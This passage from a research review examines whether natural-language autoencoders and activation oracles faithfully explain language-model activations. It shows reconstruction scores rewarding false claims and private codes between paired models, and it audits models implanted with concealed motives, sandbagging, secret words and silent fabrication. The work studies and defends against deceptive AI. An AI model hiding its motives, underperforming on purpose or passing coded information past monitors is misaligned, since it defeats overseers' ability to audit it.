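where μ(c) is the share of all activations for which the claim is true. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation and scores zero. A claim that holds for one activation in a thousand scores three times as much as one that holds for one in ten. The difficulty is that nobody knows μ for most claims, so in practice researchers ask a judge whether an answer is specific, and Bauer and colleagues warn that such judgements need careful prompts and spot checks by hand.

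### Was the oracle ignorant or just biased towards "No"?

The earlier tests also reported near-chance results on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a target model was flattering the user. Bauer and colleagues attribute these results to the oracles' bias towards "No". With this bias, one oracle was right only half the time, even though it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 83% of the time (an area under the ROC curve, or AUC, of 0.83).

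An oracle's accuracy can be much lower than its AUC. Suppose its score for "Yes" minus its score for "No" is −1 whenever the target is flattering the user and −3 whenever it isn't. Both numbers are negative, so the oracle always answers "No" and is right half the time on a balanced test. But the flattering cases always score higher, so the AUC is a perfect 1. A researcher who moved the threshold from 0 to −2 would get every case right.

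This reply explains Bauer and colleagues' result well, but it may not explain the earlier one. The earlier test of flattery also reported an AUC, of only 0.60. A general preference for "No" could have lower that figure if the researchers calculated it from the oracle's yes-or-no answers, but not if they used its scores. The test used only 20 prompts, so an AUC of 0.60 is consistent with either chance or a fairly good oracle.

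Some poor results may also come from giving the oracle too few activations. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it was given only the last activation, and 2.10 when it was given the activations of the last 50 tokens. The second score is still low, but it was higher than that of an ordinary copy of Qwen that had read the whole text.

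AUC is the right measure of whether activations contain a signal that an oracle can pick up. Accuracy is closer to what an auditor experiences when reading an answer, because the auditor would need a set of known cases to find the right threshold. Neither measure helps with open-ended answers, where an oracle can invent a reason or a name and there is no "Yes" score to adjust.

### When the text is the wrong standard

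A claim that the source text doesn't support may still describe something the target model has worked out. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool returned its result and then relied on its own answer. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, also found signs of a number ending in 91 while Claude was reading the problem. A judge given only the problem's text would not find 491 there, but could count it as a reasonable inference after doing the arithmetic.

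In a broader test, Bazzani and Mossing collected blog posts, old books and English essays, and removed any that stated or directly implied the author's age group, the period or the writer's native language. They then asked Qwen3-8B to identify these attributes from either the text itself or NLA explanations of its own activations on that text. Qwen did better with the explanations under almost all of the 32 wordings they tried. The explanations evidently contained correct information that Qwen could not report from the text, and a strict check against the source text might well have marked that information as unsupported.

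Claude Opus 4.8, however, could infer the same attributes from the text far more accurately than Qwen could. If a judge accepts reasonable inferences, as Lek and colleagues' judge does, a stronger judge will accept more of them, and the same explanation will get a lower false-claim rate. Source support therefore partly measures how much the judge can infer from the text.

None of this justifies most of the failed claims. The target model is very unlikely to have represented Kristopher Ellis just after it read the name Di'Jonn Grizzell, and Lek and colleagues had already excluded explicit claims about hidden computation from their rates. A false-claim rate measured on the text doesn't show whether the excluded claims are more or less accurate than the rest.

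## Does rebuilding the activation prove the explanation true?

A judge can compare an explanation with the source text only where its claims are about the text. The reconstructor in an NLA scores every explanation, whatever it is about. If a few paragraphs of English are enough to rebuild an activation of several thousand numbers, they must capture much of what the activation held. But tests by several researchers have found that a good reconstruction doesn't show that each individual claim is true.

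### The case for trusting the score

The reconstructor receives only the explanation, not the activation or the source text, so anything it gets right about a particular activation must come from the explanation's words. A close match is very unlikely to be luck, because two unrelated lists of several thousand numbers almost never point in similar directions. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto compared reconstructions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with activations they didn't belong to and found an average similarity of about zero. When compared with the right activations, the reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

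Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured usefulness more directly by testing their three Claude NLAs at several points in training on tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation. Performance improved as FVE rose, though some gains were small. The NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions. The explanations also generally agreed with the output of sparse autoencoders, a separate tool that breaks an activation into a small number of learned directions.

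An auditor would also like to use the reconstruction score as evidence for statements that nobody can check directly, such as "the model suspects a test". This requires the reconstructor to treat each statement as true and to do worse when one is false. A good reconstruction would then imply that the explanation contains few false statements.

### Deleting claims one at a time

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims from explanations of ordinary text and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, removing a true claim worsened it more than removing a false one, and removing a false claim related to the subject worsened it more than removing an unrelated false one. Both patterns were noisy in individual texts, and the researchers call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

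Šekrst and Geld think this ordering shows that the reconstructor responds to closeness rather than truth. A true claim about a text tends to produce an activation near the right one, a related falsehood produces one somewhat further away, and an irrelevant falsehood produces one further still. On their view, truth matters only because true claims are usually the closest. The ordering could also reflect partial truth, since a related falsehood is often partly true. Naming the wrong Joseon king, for example, still implies that the text is about the dynasty. But an auditor can't tell from the explanation which part of the claim to keep.

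Repetition also makes deletion a poor test of single claims. If an explanation mentions Korea in four places, removing any one mention may make the reconstruction almost no worse, even though all four are true. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment doesn't show how claims about beliefs or plans affect the reconstruction.

### Training an NLA on false descriptions

If the reward favours truth, training should correct an NLA that starts out writing poor explanations. Lek and colleagues cite experiments that tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters used Anthropic's released code with a fifth of the usual number of documents, and changed only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the warm start. With normal descriptions, their NLA reached an FVE of 0.70.

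The researchers first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description. This was a famous demand of the Roman senator Cato the Elder, and it presumably reflected nothing in Qwen's activations. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with the sentence. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total, it had dropped the sentence completely. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes doesn't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, so the verbalizer got more reward by using the space for something else.

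Next, Claude wove a love of Carthage into its descriptions. For example, it described an unfinished list as having the momentum of the city's merchant networks. This was slightly harder to remove. After 100 training steps, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps only 0.6% did. At the end of training, the word appeared in two of 1,000 explanations, one of which referred to Carthage College, and neither expressed any fondness for the city.

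So training removes material unrelated to the activation. False claims about the text are a harder case, because they can vary with the activation. In the main experiment, the researchers asked Claude to identify the important features of each passage and then, instead of stating them, to write related but entirely false nonsense. Given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that arpilleras came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

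The table compares the NLA that started from these descriptions with the normal one. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the claims were true of the text for 1,000 new passages, and it gave partial credit generously.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when rebuilding from Claude's descriptions, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
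| True claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After training, the NLA with the false start reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, but more than 99% of its claims were still untrue. The two NLAs look nearly equivalent by FVE alone, although the normal one made true claims about eleven times as often. Training slightly increased the share of true claims from the false-start NLA but reduced it for the normal one.

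In a later and less thorough run, one of the experimenters trained an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of describing it. When the reconstructor received the real tokens, it reached an FVE of 0.81, better than it did with any description, because it is a shortened copy of the target model and can recompute much of the activation from the text. The verbalizer was bad at recovering the tokens, and after the warm start the pair scored only 0.19. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.67, the same as a normal NLA trained for comparison. By then the verbalizer was writing loose imitations of the source. For a passage of paleo diet recipes, it made up text about a paleo cookbook.

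These experiments used one small model, and even its normal NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. A larger model might not learn to reconstruct activations so well from falsehoods. But for this model, ordinary descriptions, deliberate falsehoods and imitations of the source all led to nearly the same reconstruction score.

### How can false text rebuild an activation?

The experimenters suggest two explanations. One is that a few true words account for most of the reconstruction. Even when Claude was told to make everything false, it almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and the final paragraph of an NLA explanation is about that word. *Some observations about NLA explanations* describes a test of how much this paragraph matters, using the released NLA for Gemma-3-12B and 40,000 tokens from ordinary text and chats. This NLA's explanations usually have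 three paragraphs. Removing the first two barely affected reconstruction, while removing the last made it much worse. The experimenters who used the Carthage sentence also trained an NLA on final paragraphs alone, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps.

If this is the main reason, an explanation can get most of its score from describing where the text stops. The score is then a very weak check on the paragraphs about the subject and situation, which an auditor is more likely to care about.

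The other explanation is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "Portuguese" whenever the text was about Latin America and "Japanese" whenever it was about Portugal. Both claims would always be false, yet the reconstructor could learn what each one stood for. Even a less exact pattern would be enough, as long as the false claims made for texts about textiles differed from those made for texts about tax law.

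*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a blog post about an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B, provides some preliminary evidence for this. It reports a test in which the names, numbers and quotations in 400 explanations were replaced with others of the same kind, so that Bing Maps became Stripe Payment and Redmond became Austin. This lowered FVE by 0.219, more than half of the NLA's total. Rewriting the topics and style while keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072. Yet about 90% of the specifics had no support in the source text, so the reconstructor seems to have been getting much of its information from false details. The difference was even larger in an NLA that Anthropic had released, where replacing the specifics lowered FVE by 0.394 and rewriting the topics and style lowered it by 0.103.

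However, this test doesn't fully separate the two explanations. The replaced specifics included quotations, and some of those probably came from the paragraph about the last token, which is often right. Both explanations may well be partly correct.

### Flipping a claim instead of deleting it

Dingeto uses a more precise test of whether the score depends on a claim. It starts from the similarity between the rebuilt activation ĥ and the original h, rescaled so that chance is 0:

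$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - f}{1 - f}$$

Here f is the average similarity between reconstructions and activations that they don't belong to. A language model then changes a single claim c in the explanation z to a false alternative or a different value, leaving the rest alone. The edited explanation is written z with the subscript ¬c, and the claim's effect is the drop in score:

$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$$

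A claim counts as grounded, in the sense that the reconstruction depends on it, if the drop is larger than some threshold τ.

In a made-up example, an explanation says the text is about the Joseon dynasty and describes events in 1519. If f is 0.20 and the similarity is 0.84, the score is 0.80. Changing 1519 to 1619 lowers the similarity to 0.832 and the score to 0.79. Changing Joseon to Ming lowers them to 0.76 and 0.70. With a threshold of 0.05, the dynasty is grounded because changing it lowered the score by 0.10. The year is not grounded because changing it lowered the score by only 0.01, so the verbalizer could have written almost any year for nearly the same reward.

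Dingeto applied the test to 1,517 specific claims by the released Qwen NLA. Only 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. The edits had to be small for the test to be fair. An earlier judge often rewrote the surrounding text as well, which inflated the share of grounded claims about sevenfold.

These percentages are lower bounds because reconstruction is not very sensitive. In a control, a related method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the flip test missed grounded claims equally often, the true share would be between 6% and 15%. This correction is rough because the control involved topics rather than details, but even with it, most specific claims would still have no measurable effect on the score.

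Many of the details were probably never in the activation in a form the reconstructor could use. Linear probes trained on the same activations recovered the general subject about three times as well as specific facts, but did poorly on both. If an activation doesn't encode the year, the reconstructor has nothing to compare a wrong year with.

The small effect of flipping single details is compatible with the blog post's finding that replacing all of them had a large effect. The overall picture stays intact when only one name among a dozen familiar clues is wrong, but a dozen wrong names together suggest a different document.

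Denamganaï measured the geometry of such edits in an NLA for the same Qwen model. Its reconstructions missed the true activation by about 22 degrees to begin with. Changing one word moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, almost at a right angle to the existing error. For angles this small, Pythagoras gives a good approximation of the new error:

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$$

The false claim therefore made the reconstruction worse by only about 0.06 degrees, matching Denamganaï's measurement. An explanation of a different conversation made it worse by almost 24 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as the false claim. In this NLA, then, the score penalised an accurate paraphrase more than a false claim that kept the original wording.

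### When "market" stands for something else

The opposite problem arises when the reconstructor depends heavily on a false claim. Dingeto studied this with small transformers trained on 120,000 stories from a fixed template. Each story gives a character's name, a place and an object, then an activity and an ending. The activation comes from a point between the object and the activity. It can't contain the activity or the ending, because the template fills those in at random later.

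In one story, Mia is in the forest with a compass and will later juggle and find a bead. An NLA with standard training generated an explanation in which Mia was at the market with a mirror and would later paint and find a shell. The activation reconstructed from this explanation still scored 0.94.

| Claim | Correct answer | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
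| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstructor hardly used the one true claim and relied on three false ones. The word "market" evidently carried some information about the activation, but not that Mia was at a market. The claim about painting had the largest effect, although the activation couldn't have encoded the activity. The verbalizer and reconstructor must have been using that part of the sentence to pass on something else.

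Dingeto calls such wording a private code, and found it in all five standard training runs. To check that the codes were conventions between the two halves of an NLA, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. For the coded parts of the story, the share of claims that counted as grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the drop wasn't simply due to a worse reconstructor.

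This is compatible with the finding of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French lowers FVE only slightly, because those changes alter the words but keep the claims. If "market" stands for "forest", the French "marché" can stand for it too. Paraphrase tests can reveal a code that depends on exact wording or word order, but they may miss a code in which one claim stands for another.

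The same tests do show which parts of an explanation matter most. When Dingeto altered explanations from the released Qwen NLA, paraphrases kept 89% of the score and explanations with their words shuffled kept 37%. Hiding the content words, such as nouns and verbs, left 4%. Denamganaï found that about one paraphrase in twenty moved the reconstruction more than a quarter of the way towards that of another conversation. A judge had found no change of meaning in these paraphrases, so a human reader probably couldn't have predicted which ones would have this effect.

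Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two kinds of rewriting that did lower FVE substantially. One made explanations more coherent by removing contradictory claims, and the other compressed them to two or three sentences. They expected this because both rewrites remove information. But two contradictory claims can't both be true, so some of the information the first rewrite removed was probably in false claims.

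Private codes like the one in Mia's story are unlikely to be common in the released Qwen NLA, because so few of its claims have any measurable effect on their own. They are more likely in the NLA trained on falsehoods. An independent reconstructor could help show whether that NLA's false claims carried information by convention or whether most of the information came from the correctly quoted last word.

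### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that no amount of reconstruction can establish what an activation does, because the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the activation. In their example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas represents Texas as a step toward the answer, Austin. An explanation could describe this representation as "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". Both phrases would work equally well for a simplified reconstructor that recovers only Texas, but only the first shows how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

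They use an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which the length of a particular stick in Paris once fixed what "one metre" referred to without explaining what a metre is. Similarly, the words of an NLA explanation can identify which activation is meant, but rebuilding the activation doesn't check anything they add about its role.

One objection is that words about an activation's role do affect the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation of the couplet, the edited reconstruction changed Claude's rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept this but reply that the new word only led the reconstructor to a different region of possible activations, and that the change in Claude's output is what showed what the original state was doing. This seems right, because "the text mentions a rabbit" and "the model plans to end the line with rabbit"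 would probably lead to similar reconstructions, though only the second mentions a plan.

Denamganaï reaches a similar conclusion from a difference between training and monitoring. A monitor has to choose between two accounts of the same activation, but an NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor never have to do this in training. This would explain why, in Denamganaï's experiments, explanations always beat those of other conversations but beat copies with one claim changed only 60% of the time. The altered copies also identified the right activation from a set of 40 almost as often as the originals did (94.9% versus 95.0% of the time).

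That 60% may reflect a weak preference for truth. When Denamganaï replaced single words mechanically, without making sure that the change made a claim false, the original won between 48% and 51% of the time. Even if the preference is real, it would be too weak to help much in checking a single claim.

Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, developed independently of Anthropic's system, applies a similar pair of models to activations from Qwen3-8B. When the system rebuilt an activation from its description, the original was the closest match among 1,000 activations 95.7% of the time and among the five closest 99.1% of the time. Chalnev warns that this "mostly confirms that the cycle is working" and doesn't show that the descriptions are good.

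The system's descriptions were often inaccurate. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, it described Sarah giving away marbles. A language model using the descriptions to identify a text's language was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, while a linear probe on the activations was right 99.5% of the time. Adding multilingual text to the training data raised the 51% to 78.5%. On arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, the descriptions never gave the exact answer in 50 attempts, although a probe could always read the first digit from the activation.

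Like choosing the right continuation of a text, picking one activation out of 1,000 takes little information. Ten independent yes-or-no facts are enough, because each one halves the number of candidates and

$$2^{10} = 1024$$

An explanation can easily rebuild that much of the activation if it gets the kind of story, the grammar of the sentence and a rough idea of the last word right, even if the characters, the objects and the language are wrong.

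The score can overlook true information as well. Lek and colleagues point out that a reconstructor that has to give a single answer does best by aiming at the average of all the activations an explanation could describe. If activations and reconstructions both have length 1, its smallest possible expected error is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

where μ(z) is that average. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average of the four directions is zero. An explanation that correctly states that the activation is horizontal rules out two of them, but left and right also average to zero, so the expected error stays at 2 and the explanation earns nothing. Real activations are rarely this symmetrical, and nobody knows how often useful information goes unrewarded for this reason. Lek and colleagues designed an alternative reward, Flow-NLA, that would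 give credit for it.

### What a high score does establish

A high reconstruction score is good evidence that the explanation came from this activation, or a very similar one, and that the verbalizer hasn't written something that would fit any text. The score can also help researchers track progress within one training run, as it did for the Claude NLAs.

FVE is much less useful for comparing different NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained three, and the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of the five evaluations. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the target models differ.

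A high score also doesn't mean that an explanation covers what an auditor cares about. FVE weights each part of the activation by how much it varies. If the part representing that the model is being tested accounted for 1% of the variance, leaving it out of the explanation would lower the score by only 0.01.

A claim has stronger support if flipping it makes the reconstruction worse, and stronger still if this also happens with an independent reconstructor. The activation then probably contains information that supports the claim over the alternative. An auditor would still need other evidence to tell whether the target model uses that information, and for what.

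Relying on the score is riskier when someone has chosen the explanation to score well. Dingeto simulated this with a small model, Pythia-160M, by replacing a true word in each explanation with one that did not occur in the text. A random false word lowered the score noticeably, but choosing the best-scoring word from all the available false ones reduced that drop by about 87%.

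## Can planted secrets and planted goals expose invention?

Neither the input text nor the reconstruction score can show whether a claim about a hidden belief or goal is true. Researchers therefore train a secret, a fact or a motive into a target model, or add a concept directly to its activations, and then check whether the explainer reports it. PersonaQA, with its fictional people, was one such test.

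Researchers tested interpretability tools against known answers before trained explainers existed. FIND, a 2023 benchmark from MIT researchers, tested how well these tools could describe functions whose behaviour its designers already knew. Newer benchmarks hide the known behaviour inside a whole language model. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent investigates such models, and it can be given a tool that returns an activation oracle's answers about the target's activations on 50 prompts.

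### What a sound test needs

When researchers plant a secret or goal in a model, they know the right answer. But a right answer is evidence that the explainer read the activations only if it couldn't have come from anywhere else. If the activations didn't contain the information, a wrong answer doesn't count against the explainer.

| What could mislead the researcher | Precaution |
|---|---|
| The prompt or the question gives the secret away. | Use prompts and questions that don't mention it. |
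| The explainer learned the secret itself. | Build the explainer from the version before the implant. |
| The explainer says the same thing about every model. | Run it on the unaltered model and on models with other implants. |
| The researcher tried many layers, tokens and questions and kept the best. | Choose them on separate models, then leave them fixed. |
| The secret never reached the activations. | Check that the model acts on it, and look for it with a probe. |

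Researchers most easily neglect the unaltered model, because running the explainer on it can only produce bad news. Without it, they know how often the explainer reports a secret that exists (the hit rate, H) but not how often it reports one that doesn't (the false-alarm rate, F). Both affect how much a report is worth:

$$\frac{P(\text{secret} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{no secret} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{H}{F} \times \frac{P(\text{secret})}{P(\text{no secret})}$$

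Suppose an oracle reports a hidden goal in 60% of the models that have one and in 5% of those that don't. If half the models in a benchmark have a hidden goal, 92% of the oracle's reports of a hidden goal will be right. If only one model in fifty has one, which may be closer to an auditor's situation, about 20% of the same oracle's reports will be right.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses an oracle to judge whether eight altered models are lying when they deny having a hidden goal. With the false-positive rate fixed at 2%, the oracle caught between 13% and 99% of the lies told by seven of the models. It caught only 6% of the lies (18 of 282) told by the eighth, which deliberately underperforms in mathematics. The detection rate varied so much between models that testing only one could have given a misleading picture of the oracle's accuracy.

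### A word the model must not say

The most widely used implant is the secret word in the game of Taboo. Karvonen and colleagues took 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B. Other researchers had trained each version on hints about a different word, such as "moon" or "cloud". The word doesn't appear in the training data, so each model had to infer it from the hints. When prompted for the word, the models gave harmless replies. An oracle built from the original Gemma then received the activations and a question about the secret word.

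The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. An explainer that always answered "moon" would be right for one model in 20, or 5% of the time. The earlier method did no better than that, and the oracle, though clearly better, still failed in most of its attempts.

The score depends heavily on the set-up. On Qwen3-8B, Bersia and Gaintseva's oracle named the word 94% of the time for models trained only to give hints. The score can also depend heavily on which tokens' activations the oracle receives. Karvonen and colleagues trained one oracle only on the LatentQA questions. It scored 4.4% with the activations for the whole prompt and 21.6% with a single activation, from the token that opens the model's reply. The whole prompt worked better in most of their other tests. They point out that an auditor who doesn't know the answer can't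 easily find the best choice by trial and error.

The same team tested two other kinds of secret. In one, the target had learned to assume that the user was male, or female, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The oracle had to answer only "Male" or "Female", so a guess would be right half the time. If asked about an unaltered model with no opinion about the user's gender, the oracle would have to confabulate, because neither answer would be correct.

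In the other test, a version of Llama 3.3 70B followed an instruction written in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, without revealing what the instruction said. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. Prompting the target worked better than either, for example by having it continue a user's message that began with "The secret is". This secret also breaks the rule about prompts. Anyone could decode the instruction from the input text, so recovering it doesn't require privileged information.

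### Adding a concept by hand

When an explainer misses a trained secret, the secret may not have been in that activation. Concept injection removes most of this doubt because researchers add a known direction to the activations while the model is running. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used this technique in 2025 and found that models could sometimes name a concept injected into their own processing.

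Bazzani and Mossing adapted it for NLAs. For each of 58 concepts, they had Claude write 64 contrasting pairs of passages and used the resulting activations to find a direction v for the concept. While Qwen3-8B read ordinary educational web pages, they changed its activations at layer 12:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, m\, v$$

Here v has length 1, m is the median size of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. The NLA described the resulting activations, and a language model judged whether the description mentioned the concept. As a control, setting α to zero gives the false-alarm rate on the same pages.

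Bazzani and Mossing left out one concept, xylophones, because its direction didn't make Qwen talk about xylophones. This was the right decision, because if the direction didn't represent xylophones in Qwen, an NLA would have been correct not to mention them.

Their standard NLA, trained on layer 24, named the injected concept more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18. Qwen has done more processing by layer 24, so the concept may have faded or turned into something else. A miss at layer 24 is therefore harder to attribute to the NLA than a miss at layer 12.

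Concept injection tests whether an NLA is sensitive to a topic. It pushes every token in the same direction, whereas a real plan or suspicion may be weaker and appear at only a few tokens. An NLA that mentions deception after that concept is injected has detected the topic, but it may still be unable to distinguish a model that intends to deceive from one that is reading a spy novel.

### A motive from a study that never existed

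Auditors are usually more interested in motives than in words. In earlier work, Anthropic researchers gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motive called reward-model sycophancy, which means doing whatever the model believes will score highly with reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. They first trained it on documents about a fictional University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, including a preference for recipes that include chocolate and an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal doing so.

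Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit this model. The agent could talk to the model and use various combinations of tools. It won if it established in its report that the model knew of the biases as a documented phenomenon, so noticing chocolate in an omelette recipe was not enough. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, saw the chocolate, ran the NLA on the reply, and found the phrase "known reward model biases" in the NLA's explanations.

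The source of this information is less clear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on generic text that never mentioned the Oxford study, but they started it from the altered model, as they would when auditing a real model. The verbalizer's initial weights therefore already contained information about the study. When an explanation names Oxford, the name may come from the activation or from those weights.

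An auditor who only wants to know what the target has learned can use the clue in either case, because the verbalizer inherited its memory from the target. The difference matters if the auditor wants to conclude that the target was thinking about the study when it added the chocolate. If the verbalizer recalled the study from its own memory, that conclusion would rest on a confabulation, even though the target had learned about the study and the study did shape its behaviour.

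There is some evidence that the NLA's explanations drew on the activations and not just on knowledge in the verbalizer's weights. The NLA used activations from just before the middle of the model. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through produced explanations that mentioned specific biases but not reward models. If these NLAs also started from the altered model, which seems likely, they started with the same knowledge in their weights, so the difference probably came from the activations. Earlier work on the model had also found internal features for reward-model bias near the middle and none at later layers. A more direct check would be to give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5, since any mention of the Oxford study would have to come from the verbalizer.

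The win rates also come from a single altered model, so they don't measure how often an agent would raise a false alarm. The agent's instructions were to find the root cause of the model's misalignment, which presupposes that the model is misaligned. Given the same instructions and an ordinary model, an agent might well use an NLA's many unsupported claims to confidently report a hidden motive.

The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases the agents found. It also didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining documents. These agents often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford study almost immediately.

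### Mistakes that nobody planted

Researchers can know the right answer without altering the model. In three of their evaluations, Bazzani and Mossing use an ordinary Qwen3-8B and get the answers from existing labels, from rerunning the model, or from tasks that nobody could complete honestly.

One evaluation tests for knowledge that a model has but can't state when asked. In it, Qwen could identify an author's age group, period or native language better from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text. The documents came with labels, so the correct answers are known. But the verbalizer is a trained copy of Qwen and may have combined clues that the target represented separately, as in Anthropic's example of the Irish user. The result shows that the activations contained enough information to make the inference, but not whether the target had made it.

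In another evaluation, the task is to explain why a model gave a wrong answer. Qwen sees 31 multiple-choice questions. In the first 30, a black square marks the correct option, and in the last one it marks a wrong option. When Qwen gets the last question wrong, the researchers remove the misleading square and ask again.

| Answer with the square | Answer without the square | Classification |
|---|---|---|
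| the marked wrong option | the correct option | misled by the hint |
| a wrong option | the same wrong option | not misled |

They asked each question five times in each form and dropped any that didn't get the same answer at least four times. This left 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. A language model then read the NLA's explanation of the last square and estimated the probability that the hint had misled Qwen.

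This design is particularly good at exposing invention. Both groups have the misleading square and a wrong answer, so an explainer can't succeed by reporting that the text contains a hint. An NLA that always gave the plausible explanation that the model trusted the pattern would score no better than chance. The NLAs' scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 training updates, and none of the changes to the recipe raised them much. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

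In the third evaluation, on silent fabrication, Qwen has to look up an identifier, find a citation or check a status with a broken tool. The researchers kept the cases in which Qwen reliably made up a value without disclosing it. They checked whether NLA explanations of the value contained signs that Qwen represented it as made up, such as "mock license records". The same procedure raised a false alarm about 1% of the time on transcripts without a fabrication.

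The 1% figure is reassuring, but its significance depends on how similar the transcripts are. A broken tool followed by a neat answer looks suspicious to any reader, and a verbalizer could write "mock" for that reason alone. The hardest comparison would be with transcripts in which a tool fails and Qwen then finds the real value another way. Results also varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use the test to compare types of NLA.

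The best amount of training depended on the evaluation. Averaged over 12 runs of 500 updates each, scores for Taboo words and injected concepts kept rising for most of training. Scores for identifying a book's period and for naming a plausible method behind a mathematical answer fell after the steep early gains, even though the NLAs were still getting better at rebuilding activations.

Bazzani and Mossing attribute this to an NLA's limited space. If the period of a book contributes little to the reconstruction, training will replace it with something that contributes more. An auditor who picked the NLA with the best reconstruction score could therefore get one that is worse at the auditor's task. For the same reason, good results on Taboo don't guarantee that an NLA can find anything else.

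### Subtracting the original model

If a company has a copy of the model from before some later training, auditors can compare the two versions. They run both on the same prompt and subtract one activation from the other:

$$\Delta h = h_{\text{altered}} - h_{\text{original}}$$

Both versions read the same text, so much of what they represent about it should cancel out in the difference between them, leaving mostly the effect of the later training. Text inversion is then less of a problem, because the difference contains less of the text to recover.

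In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether NLAs can describe such differences despite being trained only on single activations. As a preliminary step, they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and checked whether the explanation included "queen". Across thousands of such combinations, the explanations included the right word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted one. In cases where the added word alone never produced the right answer, the combination still produced it in 77% to 82% of explanations, so the NLAs were not just giving associations with one of the input words.

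The researchers then compared Taboo versions of four models from three families with the originals, using neutral prompts such as a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The explanations recovered the secret word for most of the models. As a control, the researchers counted how often the explanations for each model mentioned the other models' secret words. Most words came up clearly more often for the model that was hiding them. But the NLAs mentioned "book" frequently for every model, and "song" to a lesser extent, so the high hit rate for "book" was almost no evidence that they had detected the secret.

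A study that had measured only hits would have counted "book" among its best results. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend using models with other implants as a control before interpreting any description of a difference. The unaltered model can't provide this control directly, because subtracting it from itself leaves zero.

The control was also useful when the researchers trained the NLAs further, rewarding them for naming the secret words of six Taboo models. An NLA could earn that reward by mentioning more nouns of the kind that people choose as secret words. On Taboo models held out of training, the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B named the correct word in 35.8% of explanations, up from 9.2%. It usually named each of the other words in less than 2% of explanations, so it had become better at reading differences. The gain for Gemma-3-12B was much smaller, from 5.9% to 10.0%.

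Secrets with no single keyword were harder to uncover. Three versions of Qwen2.5-7B had each learned to give one kind of harmful advice, which was bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. An AI agent used each method's output to try to work out what the training had been about, and a grader scored its conclusion from 1 to 5. The average was 2.7 with NLAs, 3.2 with an activation oracle and 3.6 with an older method that combines several simpler tools. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.8. NLA explanations tend to open with a description of the genre, such as a blog-style article, and the agents often mistook this recurring description for the main finding.

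### Are implants too easy to read?

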